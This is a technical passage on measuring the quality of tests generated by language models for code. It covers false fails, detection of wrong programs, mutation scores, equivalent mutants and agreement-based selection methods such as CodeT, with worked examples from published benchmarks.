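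OpenAI chose these problems because models kept failing them, so the rate for the rest is probably much lower. Even if all the others are sound, the faulty ones make up at least 16% of the benchmark. The best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. As models improve, bad tests cause a larger share of their failures.

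OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited this benchmark as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes how a review of the models' attempts, the task data and the records of failed runs flagged likely flaws in the evaluation. The same approach works for generated tests, where the first ones to inspect are those that good programs keep failing.

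Faults like these matter for assertion accuracy because evaluators often use supplied tests to choose their references, as Wang and colleagues did with QwQ-32B. If a supplied test rejects correct programs, the evaluator may discard a good reference and keep one that shares the test's mistake.

### Using several correct programs

A better way to find false fails is to run each test on several correct programs that different people or models wrote independently. Liang and colleagues propose a measure for this. For a test suite T and a set P⁺ of programs known to satisfy the task,

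RejectLegal(T) = (number of programs in P⁺ that fail T) / (number of programs in P⁺).

They recommend the formula but haven't measured any system with it. It also applies to a single test. For example, the looser version of the frequency task permits both 1 and 2 as answers for the list 1 2 2 3 1 4. The reference and two other correct programs might return 1, while a fourth correct program returns 2.

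| Test accepts | Agrees with reference | RejectLegal |
|---|---|---|
| only 1 | yes | 25% |
| only 2 | no | 75% |
| only 3 | no | 100% |
| 1 or 2 | yes | 0% |

Comparison with a single reference solution accepts the first test and rejects the second, although both are too strict. RejectLegal detects both, and its value also suggests the cause. A wrong assertion on a legal input should fail every correct program, while a test that accepts only one of several permitted answers fails only some of them.

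The programs have to be truly different. If every program for the triplet task sorts its list first, they will all return the same order, and a test that requires that order will have a RejectLegal of zero. The programs also have to be correct. If one of them has a bug, a good test that exposes the bug will look like a false fail. When the programs return different answers for an input, someone should check whether the task allows several answers, the input is illegal, or one of the programs is wrong.

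A handful of programs for one task gives a rough estimate. A suite that rejects 45% of all correct programs would still accept all five in a random sample of five about 5% of the time. Averaging over many tasks reduces this error. Comparisons between checkpoints should keep the number of tests per suite the same, because each extra test is another chance to reject a correct program. RejectLegal should also be reported with a measure of how many wrong programs the suite catches, since a suite that accepts everything gets a perfect score of zero.

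## Detecting known wrong programs

To measure how many wrong programs a test suite catches, an evaluator runs it on a pool of programs already known to be wrong. The suite's *detection rate* is the share of these programs that fail at least one valid test. The rest are false passes, so the false-pass rate is 100% minus the detection rate. Both rates depend heavily on which programs are in the pool and on how the evaluator handles wrong tests.

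### Where the wrong programs come from

Contest sites hold millions of submissions, often with a verdict for every official test. Luo, Huang and colleagues built TC-Bench, a benchmark for test generators, starting from 2.2 million submissions to 3,321 problems (*How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, 2025). Contestants wrote these programs, so their mistakes may differ from a language model's.

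Another option is to sample programs from language models and keep some that fail the reference tests. In *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) sampled sixteen programs from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for each task in MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests per task. They kept one faulty program for each of 325 tasks. For ATGen, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write faulty programs for contest-style problems and set aside 911 problem-program pairs for evaluation.

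Software projects also keep a record of their past bugs. The version before a fix is a wrong program, and the version after it is presumably correct. Evaluators can plant artificial bugs in correct programs too, as they do to compute mutation scores.

### Wrong tests look powerful

If incorrect tests counted toward the detection rate, a test generator that started making more mistakes would seem to get better at detecting wrong programs. For example, a test that expects a word when the task asks for a number rejects every wrong program, but it also rejects every correct one. More plausible mistakes have nearly the same effect. With the rates used earlier for tester B, a correct test rejects 70% of wrong programs and an incorrect test rejects 90%, because few programs happen to produce the same wrong answer that the test expects.

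UTRL avoids this by running every test on the reference solution first. Lee and colleagues illustrate their discrimination measure with five tests and six sampled programs. The reference solution passes tests 1, 3 and 5, so the system ignores tests 2 and 4. Programs 1, 3, 4 and 5 each fail at least one of the three valid tests, while programs 2 and 6 pass all three. The score is

(sampled programs that fail at least one valid test) / (all sampled programs) = 4/6 = 0.667.

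(The equation printed in the paper has a slip: taken literally, it counts programs that *pass* at least one valid test. The paper's text and illustration both use the measure given here.)

This is not quite a detection rate, because the sampled programs may include correct ones. The suite caught every wrong program if programs 2 and 6 are correct, but missed a third of the wrong programs if those two are wrong.

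Ignoring invalid tests also means the score doesn't reflect how many there were. UTRL's reward therefore has a second term, the share of the suite's tests that are valid. If a suite has fewer tests than a set minimum, UTRL divides by that minimum instead, so a single trivial test can't earn full marks.

Liang and colleagues propose a measure that leaves the wrong tests in. For a suite T and a set P⁻ of programs known to be faulty,

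DetectFault(T) = (number of programs in P⁻ that fail T) / (number of programs in P⁻).

They recommend reporting DetectFault beside RejectLegal, the share of correct programs that the suite rejects. DetectFault minus RejectLegal is Youden's J for the whole suite. J is zero for a useless suite, whether it contains the "banana" test and scores 100% on both measures or accepts every program and scores 0% on both.

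Filtering out wrong tests can make a large difference. Sixteen unfiltered tests from tester B reject nearly every program, correct or not. After filtering, the suite still rejects nearly every wrong program but no longer rejects correct ones. The filtered score measures how well the tests work when a reference solution is available to check them, and the unfiltered pair of scores measures how well they work without one.

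A test for a historical bug should fail on the buggy version of the code and pass on the fixed one. In *Test Wars*, Abdullin, Derakhshanfar and Panichella (2025) had three tools write tests for the buggy versions of 136 Java classes, then ran the tests on both versions. EvoSuite captured 5.88% of the bugs. Kex, which finds inputs by solving the conditions in the code, captured 7.35%, and a tool using GPT-4o captured none. GPT-4o is now an old model, and only 58% of its tests compiled.

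Even these low rates may overstate how many bugs the tests detect. Abdullin and colleagues counted a bug as captured if the test results differed between the two versions, which includes tests that pass on the buggy version and fail on the fixed one. EvoSuite tends to write such tests because its assertions are based on what the current code does.

### Revealing a bug and predicting the right output

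UTRL's test generator receives only the task. A model that also receives the faulty program can write a test for its specific bug, but it then has to find an input that triggers the bug and determine what a correct program would return. Prasad and colleagues measured these two abilities separately on 170 MBPP+ tasks whose faulty programs pass between 50% and 95% of the reference tests.

"Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging" compares models that saw only the task, models that also saw the faulty program and tried to break it, and models trained with the paper's method, UTGen. To make the training examples, a model introduces errors into reference programs and looks for inputs that reveal them. The original programs supply the expected outputs.

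| Model | Setting | Input reveals the bug | Output is right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | task only | 26.3% | 57.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | sees faulty program | 39.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | UTGen | 42.0% | 58.0% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | task only | 25.3% | 47.3% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | sees faulty program | 52.0% | 48.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | UTGen | 56.1% | 59.2% | 34.7% |
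| GPT-4o | task only | 23.9% | 57.3% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o | sees faulty program | 54.5% | 60.4% | 33.3% |

For the untrained 7B model, seeing the faulty program raises the rate of bug-revealing inputs by 13.5 points but lowers accuracy by 16.5 points, so the share of useful tests hardly changes. According to Prasad and colleagues, this trade-off arises because the inputs most likely to expose a bug are often edge cases, whose outputs are harder to work out.

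The trade-off seems to depend on the model. When the 32B model and GPT-4o saw the faulty program, they became slightly more accurate, and their share of useful tests roughly doubled or better. DeepSeek-V3, another large model, lost 5.5 points of accuracy but still nearly doubled its useful tests. The UTGen-trained 7B model predicts the right output for 48% of the bug-revealing inputs it finds, compared with 65% of its other inputs. For GPT-4o with the faulty program in view, the figures are 61% and 59%. The trade-off therefore probably comes more from small models' difficulty in working out hard outputs than from testing itself.

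Li and colleagues use the same two requirements for ATGen but name them differently. Their "attack rate" counts only tests that reveal the bug and have the right output, while Prasad and colleagues' "attack rate" does not depend on whether the predicted output is right. The table below gives ATGen's results on the 911 pairs. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the detection rate among valid tests.

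| Model | Output is right | Right and reveals the bug | Share of right tests that reveal the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 26.6% | 14.4% | 54% |
| UTGen 7B | 31.8% | 16.2% | 51% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 41.2% | 23.4% | 57% |
| ATGen 7B, fixed faulty programs | 71.6% | 34.0% | 48% |
| ATGen 7B, adversarial | 74.4% | 37.0% | 50% |

Training more than doubled the share of useful tests, and almost all of the gain came from better output prediction. Correct tests were no more likely to reveal the bug than before training, although this comparison is imperfect because the untrained model may have written correct tests mainly for easier problems. Anyone tracking only the last column would have concluded that training achieved nothing, while the column before it, read alone, might have suggested that the model had become better at finding bugs.

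The adversarial version keeps replacing the faulty programs during training. When the test generator catches a program, the system samples others and looks for one that passes the generated test but fails the human-written tests. This added three points, or about 27 of the 911 pairs. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on ordinary faulty programs.

A single combined rate can also hide large differences between testers. Li and colleagues trained one version with separate rewards for right outputs and bug-revealing inputs, and another with a reward only for achieving both at once. The first version found bug-revealing inputs 63% of the time and gave the right output 45% of the time. The second found bug-revealing inputs 48% of the time and gave the right output 68% of the time. Both produced useful tests about 30% of the time.

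### How the pool decides the result

If the bugs are too easy, good and mediocre testers both score well, so the scores can't distinguish them. Prasad and colleagues also used HumanEvalFix, a set of programs with errors that people introduced deliberately. These programs fail all of their reference tests, so almost any valid test will catch them. After three rounds of debugging with UTGen's tests, Qwen2.5 7B had repaired 83% of them, compared with 29% of the 170 harder programs. Repair requires more than detection, so these rates are only indirect evidence of how easy the bugs are to detect.

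How hard a bug is to catch also depends on which model writes the tests. Li and colleagues divided their pairs into easy, medium and hard thirds by how often an untrained Qwen2.5-7B caught the bug. ATGen's rate of useful tests falls from 51% on the easy third to 21% on the hard third. GPT-4o's rate is 19% on both, so the programs that were hard for Qwen were no harder for GPT-4o than the easy ones.

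Near-duplicates distort the score in another way. If 90 of 100 wrong programs contain the same off-by-one error and the other ten each have a different bug, a suite that catches only the off-by-one error has a detection rate of 90% but finds just one of eleven bugs. Common mistakes tend to be easy to catch, so duplicates usually raise scores. On 100 contest problems, Luo and colleagues found that one method caught nearly 100% of the wrong submissions but only a little over 50% of the programs selected for TC-Bench. Picking twenty wrong programs at random gave scores close to those for the full set, as expected, because a random sample contains common and rare bugs in about the same proportions.

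Mislabeled programs can also inflate the detection rate. Suppose there are 100 wrong programs, and weak reference tests miss 20 of them, leaving 80 in the pool. The generated tests catch 72 of those 80 and would catch 5 of the missed 20. The measured detection rate is 90%, but the true rate is 77%, because the programs with the subtlest bugs were left out of the pool.

If the 20 missed programs are labeled correct, they also cause tests that expose their bugs to be counted as false fails. Labeling a correct program wrong lowers the highest possible score, because no valid test can reject that program.

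Official contest tests can leave bugs undiscovered. Luo and colleagues found that some programs that had only given wrong answers on the official tests crashed or ran out of time on generated ones. They reran a sample of these programs with fewer jobs on the server, and the failures persisted, so overload was not the cause. If generated tests can expose new faults in rejected programs, some accepted programs probably have undiscovered faults too.

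### Choosing a compact, diverse pool

TC-Bench tries to deal with both easy bugs and duplicates. For each problem, Luo and colleagues record every wrong program's results on the official tests as a row, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. A program that fails only the last of three tests becomes 001. Stacking these rows gives a matrix like the execution matrix described earlier.

They then drop problems where one test catches every wrong program, since a tester could get full marks by finding that test. They also remove programs that fail more than 80% of the tests, and problems with too little variety among their wrong programs.

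The number of programs to keep is the *rank* of the matrix, the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. The rows 001, 010 and 011 have rank two, because adding the first two gives the third. If the rank is R, some set of R official tests is also enough to catch every program in the matrix. The results on all the other tests are weighted sums of the results on those R, so a program that passed all R would pass every official test and couldn't be in the pool.

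Any two of the three rows above would work, so Luo and colleagues choose the set with the lowest average overlap. The overlap between two programs is the number of tests that both fail divided by the number that at least one fails. It is 1/2 for 001 and 011 and zero for 001 and 010, so 001 and 010 make the better pair. Finding the set with the lowest average is too slow for large matrices, so their algorithm, WrongSelect, starts from a random set of the right size and swaps programs as long as the average falls. It repeats this from many random starts and keeps the best set it finds. The benchmark has 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems, about eleven per problem.

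The number of wrong programs varies with the problem, which is an advantage over using a fixed number. Another benchmark in the comparison always uses five wrong programs that pass at least 60% of the tests. Test generators score low on it today, but the rank is close to 30 for some problems, so a future generator could get a perfect score on those problems while missing most kinds of failure.

Still, the rank counts patterns of test results, which only approximate kinds of mistakes. The discarded program 011 might have a third, unrelated bug, and two different bugs that fail the same official tests look identical. Minimising overlap also favours programs that fail few tests, since they have fewer failures to share. So the drop from nearly 100% to just over 50% must reflect programs with subtler bugs as well as fewer duplicates. This makes TC-Bench good for ranking test generators, but its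 scores don't estimate how many of a particular code generator's mistakes the tests would catch.

The best result on the benchmark was 63%, from a method in which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote code to generate inputs and a correct program supplied the outputs. Without access to a correct program, no combination of model and method exceeded 36%. The models tested were from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

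A higher share of valid tests doesn't always mean more wrong programs are detected. When Qwen2.5-32B wrote inputs and outputs directly, 27% of its tests were valid and they caught 15% of the wrong programs. When it wrote an input generator and a simple brute-force solution to compute the outputs, only 20% were valid, but they caught 22% of the wrong programs.

Luo and colleagues count a test as valid only if eight correct programs all pass it, and they choose these programs from the fastest submissions. A slow but correct program can run out of time on a large legal input, and the check would then throw away a good test.

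### Current programs or a fixed pool

During training, the most relevant wrong programs are those the code generator is writing now, because the tests have to catch them. These programs change with every update, so UTRL's score could drop while its test generator stayed the same.

A fixed pool of wrong programs makes scores comparable, but it can stop resembling the wrong programs the code generator currently writes. Suppose 80 programs in a pool of 100 have a common bug, which the tests catch 95% of the time, and the other 20 have a rare bug, which the tests catch 20% of the time. The detection rate on the pool is 80%. The code generator then learns to avoid the common bug, so all its new wrong programs have the rare one, and the detection rate on those is 20%. If the test generator improves until its tests catch the rare bug half the time, the detection rate rises from 20% to 50% on current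 programs, but only from 80% to 86% on the fixed pool.

As the code generator learns to solve the easier tasks, a larger share of its wrong programs comes from hard tasks, where the test generator is also more likely to get the expected output wrong. The detection rate can then fall even if the bugs on each task are no subtler than before. Comparing rates task by task helps separate the effect of harder tasks from that of subtler bugs, but a good code generator may produce only one or two wrong programs per task, too few to estimate a rate precisely.

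A fixed pool of faulty programs stays useful only while the test generator has no chance to learn its bugs, so Liang and colleagues recommend keeping those programs out of training, prompts and feedback. ATGen's 911 evaluation pairs stay the same while its training programs change, so its versions can be compared with each other. But all 911 faulty programs come from GPT-4o-mini, so a test generator that catches them more often may not be better at catching another model's mistakes.

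## Mutation scores

Collecting wrong programs takes work, and the results depend on who wrote the programs. Mutation testing generates wrong programs automatically. A tool creates many *mutants*, which are copies of a correct program with one small change each, such as a plus sign turned into a minus sign. A test catches a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The *mutation score* of a test suite is the share of mutants it catches.

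### Three changes and two tests

This Python function solves the frequency task from earlier. `Counter` tallies how often each value occurs, and the last line adds up every count that equals the highest one.

```python
def count_most_frequent(numbers):
    counts = Counter(numbers).values()
    top = max(counts)
    return sum(c for c in counts if c == top)
```

Suppose a tool makes three mutants by replacing the `==`. The weak test from earlier has the input 1 2 2 3 3 3 4 4 4 4 and the expected output 4. The sharp test has the input 7 7 8 8 9 9 and the expected output 6.

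| Comparison in the mutant | Output on the weak test | Output on the sharp test |
|---|---|---|
| `c != top` | 6 (caught) | 0 (caught) |
| `c <= top` | 10 (caught) | 6 (missed) |
| `c >= top` | 4 (missed) | 6 (missed) |

No test can catch the `>=` mutant. No count is greater than the highest count, so `>=` and `==` always select the same numbers. A mutant that behaves like the original on every input is called an *equivalent mutant*. Excluding this one raises the weak test's score from 67% to 100% and the sharp test's from 33% to 50%.

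As with detection rates, a wrong test would inflate the mutation score if failing on a mutant were enough to kill it. The wrong test from earlier fails on all three mutants, even the equivalent one. *Effective Test Generation Using Pre-trained Large Language Models and Mutation Testing* (Moradi Dakhel, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) therefore runs the original program first and corrects any expected output that disagrees with it. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2026) removes the failing tests instead. This removes many tests, since almost 43% of those in its experiments didn't pass and nearly 20% didn't compile.

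### Equivalent mutants

If equivalent mutants stay in the total, even a perfect suite scores below 100%, and how far below depends on how many there are. No algorithm can decide for every mutant whether it is equivalent, so evaluators check by hand or estimate. Suppose a suite catches 150 of 200 mutants, and an evaluator inspects ten of the 50 missed mutants and finds that four are equivalent. Then about 20 of the 50 are probably equivalent, and removing them from the total raises the score from 75% to about 83% (150/180).

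Many researchers skip this step because equivalent mutants are usually rare. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, report that 2.0% of the mutants from Major, a rule-based tool for Java, were equivalent, compared with 3.1% of those GPT-4o wrote. An error of that size hardly matters for a suite that catches 50% of all mutants, but it matters a lot for one that catches 95%, because if 3% of all mutants are equivalent, they make up three fifths of those the suite missed.

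Equivalent mutants do less harm when every measurement uses the same mutants. *TAM-Eval* (Bruches, Alperovich and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a language model improves an existing test file. It scores the file before and after the model's changes by the share of all mutants killed, using the same set both times. If one mutant in ten is equivalent, a real gain of 20 points appears as 18. The best of the six models tested, GPT-5, gained 11.7 points on average.

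### Operators and suite size

A tool's *mutation operators* are the rules it uses to change the code. In the example, the tool could also have replaced `==` with `<` and with `>`. Both tests catch these two mutants, so the sharp test's score would rise from 50% to 75% without any change to the test.

The choice of tool also affects the score in practice. Wang, Chen and colleagues made mutants for 851 real Java bugs in fifteen ways, by planting changes in the fixed version of the code. The mutation scores ranged from 51% to 79%. The rule-based tool PIT produced 340,728 mutants, while Major produced 20,831. A score of 70% therefore means little without the name of the tool and its settings.

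Larger suites also score higher, because an additional valid test can catch more mutants and those already caught still count. On UnLeakedTestBench's Python functions, Huang and colleagues found that the average score of twelve models rose from 20.32% with one test to 32.12% with two and 40.21% with five. The ranking of models can also change with the number of tests. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored slightly below CodeLlama-7B with one test (16.60% against 19.56%) but far above it with five (50.39% against 29.02%).

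Adding tests raises the mutation score less and less because new tests mostly catch mutants that the suite already catches. Konstantinou and colleagues had models write tests for Java projects one method at a time, which gave a mutation score of 33.82%, and one class at a time, which gave 22.08%. Together the suites reached only 36.55%, so the method-level suites caught nearly 90% of the mutants that the class-level suites caught.

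### How UnLeakedTestBench computes the score

Huang and colleagues call their score Mut@k, where k is the number of tests requested per function. They use Cosmic-Ray, a Python mutation tool, to generate all the mutants it can for each function, and give a suite up to 120 seconds per mutant. They describe the score as the percentage of non-equivalent mutants that the suite catches, but the definition doesn't include a way to identify the equivalent ones. Their formula also divides the number of mutants caught by the number of functions, which would give an average count rather than a percentage. Presumably the benchmark calculates a percentage for each function and averages them.

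The average mutation score seems to cover only functions with at least one valid test. With one test per function, 12.69% of the tests were correct. If the functions without a correct test had counted as zero, the average couldn't have exceeded 12.69%, yet it was 20.32%. The Code-A1 paper confirms that the mutation score is conditional on valid tests.

Averaging mutation scores only over functions with valid tests can make an improving test generator look worse. Suppose an early checkpoint writes valid tests for 20 easy functions out of 100 and catches 60% of their mutants. A later checkpoint does equally well on those functions and also writes valid tests for 20 harder ones, catching 30% of their mutants. The average falls from 60% to 45%. If functions without a valid test count as zero, the average over all 100 functions rises from 12% to 18%. An evaluator can report both figures, or compare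 the checkpoints only on functions where each has a valid test.

Some of the published scores also look wrong. Three models have identical results on TestEval, the older benchmark used for comparison: 56.71%, 64.99% and 71.25% for one, two and five tests. This is probably a copying error, so the TestEval averages may be unreliable.

### Code-A1 and self-play

Wang and colleagues compared the test generator in their system, Code-A1, with the untrained model and with a self-play system in which one model writes both the programs and the tests. Unlike Code-A1's test generator, the self-play model sees only the task when it writes tests. They reported pass@5 (the share of correct tests), mut@5 (the mutation score), and the product of the two, which they call Mul.

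| Model size | Training | pass@5 | mut@5 | Mul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | 16.29% | 22.30% | 3.63 |
| 1.5B | self-play | 23.39% | 28.91% | 6.76 |
| 1.5B | Code-A1 | 27.05% | 26.41% | 7.14 |
| 3B | none | 20.93% | 42.55% | 8.91 |
| 3B | self-play | 29.64% | 50.92% | 15.09 |
| 3B | Code-A1 | 30.86% | 49.56% | 15.29 |
| 7B | none | 28.73% | 51.25% | 14.72 |
| 7B | self-play | 35.13% | 55.57% | 19.52 |
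| 7B | Code-A1 | 37.15% | 53.14% | 19.74 |

At every model size, Code-A1 produces more correct tests and self-play catches more mutants. At 7B the two differences almost cancel, and the products (Mul) are 19.74 and 19.52. Mul alone therefore doesn't show that the systems have different strengths.

Mul also obscures where the improvement came from. Training with Code-A1 raised the 7B model's pass@5 by 29% in relative terms and its mut@5 by only 4%, so nearly all of the gain in Mul came from accuracy. The trained 3B model beats the untrained 7B model on Mul, 15.29 to 14.72, because more of its tests are correct, though it catches slightly fewer mutants, 49.56% against 51.25%. The paper nonetheless concludes from the Mul scores that co-evolution finds bug-revealing patterns more effectively than a larger model does.

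Mul, the product of pass@5 and mut@5, doesn't quite reflect the proportion of generated tests that are both valid and able to expose faults, as the paper says it does, because mut@5 is a share of mutants, not of tests. If a suite has four broken tests and one valid test that catches half the mutants, its pass@5 is 20%, its mut@5 is 50% and its Mul is 10%. Replacing the broken tests with valid ones that catch only the same mutants raises Mul to 50%, although the suite detects nothing new. More correct tests are still useful when no reference solution is available to filter out the wrong ones, but a rise in Mul could reflect either that benefit or better detection.

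The differences between Code-A1 and self-play are also small for the amount of data. Code-A1 uses a 10% subset of the benchmark, about 390 functions. For a pass@5 of 37%, the standard error is then between 1.1 and 2.4 points, depending on how strongly the five tests for a function succeed or fail together. The gaps at 7B are 2.0 points for accuracy and 2.4 for mutation score, and the mutation score is calculated from fewer functions. The same pattern at all three sizes is some evidence that the trade-off is real. However, with one test instead of five, Code-A1's 7B model catches more mutants than self-play, 35.50% against 31.42%.

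The results don't clearly show that Code-A1 does worse on mutants because its training encourages tests aimed at one program's weaknesses. Such tests might miss mutants, which have changes throughout the function. But when the 1.5B test generator was trained without access to the programs, its mut@5 fell from 26.41% to 23.52%, and its accuracy fell too. The self-play model, which also writes tests without access to the programs, reached 28.91%.

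A 4-billion-parameter CURE model had the best combined result in the paper, ahead of both systems, with a pass@5 of 36.90% and a mut@5 of 57.73%, for a Mul of 21.30. It was built on a base model that reasons at length before answering, and the base model may matter more here than the training method.

### Do mutants stand in for real bugs?

Mutation testing rests on the idea that a test sensitive to small changes in the code should also detect many real mistakes. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just and colleagues examined 357 real bugs in five Java programs. Test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real bugs, even after accounting for how much of the code they ran.

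*Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis et al., 2018) found that suite size explains much of the correlation between mutation score and real bug detection. Larger suites catch more mutants and more bugs, and among suites of the same size the correlation is weak. Even so, the suites with the highest mutation scores caught more real bugs than random suites of equal size. Comparisons between checkpoints normally keep the number of tests fixed, so a gain of a few points in mutation score is poor evidence of better bug detection.

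Mutants can help improve a test suite. MuTAP, by Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, prompts a language model with the mutants its tests missed, to generate more tests. In one example, the function under test checks whether any of three integers is the sum of the other two. The first tests caught six of ten mutants, partly because none of them made the middle integer the sum. After a mutant with that condition changed was added to the prompt, the model produced such a test, and the final suite caught nine. Across 1,710 buggy programs written by people, MuTAP's tests caught up to 468 more than those of the other methods. Some of that gain may come simply from having more tests.

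Wang, Chen and colleagues looked for mutants that resemble real bugs by checking, for each of the 851 Java bugs, whether tests that reveal the bug also fail on a mutant. Major produced at least one matching mutant for 66.9% of the bugs and PIT for 40.1%. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model prompted with examples of real bugs, did so for 91.1%. Its training data may have included some of the bugs, since 605 of the 851 come from an old public collection and the newer ones also predate the model's release.

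Such a match can be superficial, because a mutant that crashes on every input fails the bug-revealing tests along with all the others. The study therefore also uses the Ochiai coefficient, which divides the number of tests that fail on both the mutant and the real bug by the square root of the product of the two separate failure counts. If one test reveals the bug and four tests fail on the mutant, including that one, the coefficient is 1/√(1 × 4), or 0.5. A mutant that fails the same tests as the bug gets 1. The coefficient averaged 0.60 for the DeepSeek-V3 mutants, 0.36 for Major and 0.23 for PIT. Mutants from BugFarm, another method that uses language models, averaged only 0.18 with DeepSeek-V3, although tests caught 79% of them, the highest mutation score in the study. A high mutation score can therefore come from mutants that behave little like the real bugs.

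The ranking of tools by mutation score can even reverse on real bugs. In the comparison by Abdullin and colleagues, EvoSuite had the highest average mutation score, 30.56%, and the GPT-4o tool had the highest median, 6.32%. Kex scored clearly lower on mutants but captured the most real bugs, and the GPT-4o tool captured none. The counts are small, but they don't support choosing a tool by its mutation score.

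Part of the explanation is that mutation testing treats the current program as correct. This suits regression testing, which checks whether a later change breaks something that works. But to find a bug that is already there, a test has to fail on the current program. A test generator that copies a buggy function's output into its assertions can get a high mutation score and still miss the bug. Abdullin and colleagues' tools generated their tests from the buggy versions, so this problem applied to them.

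UnLeakedTestBench is also close to regression testing, because the test generator reads the function that determines the right answers. An evaluator can avoid this by planting mutants in a reference solution that the generator never sees.

Errors from misreading the task remain difficult to capture with mutation scores. Mutants resemble slips in otherwise sound code, such as one changed symbol. A language model may instead write a tidy solution to the wrong problem, such as a program that returns the highest frequency instead of the number of elements. In the worked example, the weak test has a higher mutation score than the sharp test, although the sharp test rejects more of the wrong programs in the small execution matrix.

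### A fixed set of mutants during training

To track drift, an evaluator can save one set of mutants and run every checkpoint's tests on it. With 200 tasks, 20 mutants per task and five tests each, this takes at most 20,000 short runs per checkpoint. CURE runs 256 program-test pairs per task at each training step, so 20,000 runs is about what it does for 78 tasks in a single step. The evaluator has to check for equivalent mutants but doesn't have to collect or label wrong programs.

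Unlike UTRL's measure, the score also doesn't depend on the current code generator. If the mutants are saved and the test generator is frozen, the score would vary only because the tests are sampled randomly, and repeated runs can show by how much.

The mutation score also depends on the number of valid tests. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, a request for five tests yields about two valid ones instead of four or five, so the score will probably fall even if each valid test catches as many mutants as before. To separate the two effects, the evaluator can sample until every task has the same number of valid tests and report accuracy beside the score. Tasks for which the test generator never reaches that number need a separate count, because they would otherwise drop out of the average unnoticed.

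Easy mutants make the mutation score less sensitive to changes in the test generator. MuTAP's tests caught 93.57% of the mutants on HumanEval functions in 2023, which leaves little room for a better generator to score higher. Suppose any valid test catches 90 of 100 mutants, and the generator improves from catching two of the other ten to catching six. The total score rises only from 92% to 96%, while the score on the ten hard mutants rises from 20% to 60%. If the generator later loses that ability, the total drops by the same four points, which is easy to dismiss as noise.

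The evaluator can report hard mutants separately, choosing them before training by running tests from several other models. Mutants that no model's tests catch need inspection, since they may be equivalent to the original program. Even a well-chosen set of mutants covers only the changes that the mutation operators can make. If the code generator starts to misread tasks in a new way, the mutation score can stay high while the tests accept its wrong programs, so the evaluator also needs a pool of real wrong programs.

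## Agreement checks that need no reference solution

The measures so far all rely on programs or tests that people have accepted as correct, but many tasks have neither. For those tasks, an evaluator can only check whether a model's outputs agree with each other, for instance whether its programs pass its tests. ZeroCoder uses only this kind of evidence for training.

### Grouping programs by the tests they pass

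The best-known method is *dual execution agreement*, introduced in *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). One model writes both the programs and the tests, up to 100 programs and 500 tests per task on HumanEval. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. A group's score is the number of programs in it times the number of tests they pass, and CodeT picks a program from the group with the highest score. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) still uses CodeT as a baseline.

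Suppose a model writes seven programs and four tests for the frequency task from earlier. Three of the tests are the wrong, weak and sharp ones. The fourth has the input 1 1 2 2 3 and expects 2, the highest frequency, but the right answer is 4. The table shows two possible outcomes with the same tests.

| What the programs return | Tests passed | Programs, case 1 | Score, case 1 | Programs, case 2 | Score, case 2 |
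|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 2 | 4 | **8** | 1 | 2 |
| The highest frequency | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | **12** |
| The number of distinct values | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The number of elements whose value repeats | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In case 1, counting passes would pick the program that returns the highest frequency, because two wrong tests contain the same misreading. Grouping picks the right answer, because four programs agree on it. In case 2, most of the programs contain the misreading too, so the wrong group wins with a score of 12. That is higher than the correct group's 8 in case 1, so someone who sees only the scores would trust the wrong result more.

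In practice, Chen, Zhang and colleagues use the square root of the number of programs because they think passing more tests is better evidence than having more programs that behave alike. That doesn't change the winner in either case.

Both outcomes occur with real models. On one HumanEval task, 61 correct programs that passed 218 tests outscored 30 programs that had a boundary error but passed 226. Another task was to add the first and last values of a list, but its description was ambiguous, and four programs that added up the whole list outscored three correct ones.

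With code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, CodeT raised accuracy on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%. With the weaker code-cushman-001, agreement among programs helped more than the number of tests passed. Accuracy was 33.5% without CodeT, 29.9% when the ranking used only the number of tests passed, 41.2% when it used only the size of the group, and 44.5% when it used both.

CodeT assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently, and that two wrong programs rarely behave alike. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption doesn't always hold. They found that on 53 of the 164 tasks, code-cushman-001 wrote a correct program but CodeT didn't rank it first. They attribute about 20% of these cases to causes such as ambiguous descriptions and missed corner cases, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the task.

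### Voting on the expected output

An evaluator can also keep a test's input fixed, ask the model for the expected output many times, and choose the most frequent answer. *DuET* (2026) collects votes both by running generated programs and by having a language model work through pseudocode.

Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If a task has yes/no answers and each sample is right with probability 0.6, a majority of 15 samples is right 79% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each sample is right with probability 0.4, these figures fall to 21% and 2%. When there are many possible outputs, a right answer with 40% of the votes wins easily if the wrong answers are scattered, but loses if half the samples come from the same misreading of the task.

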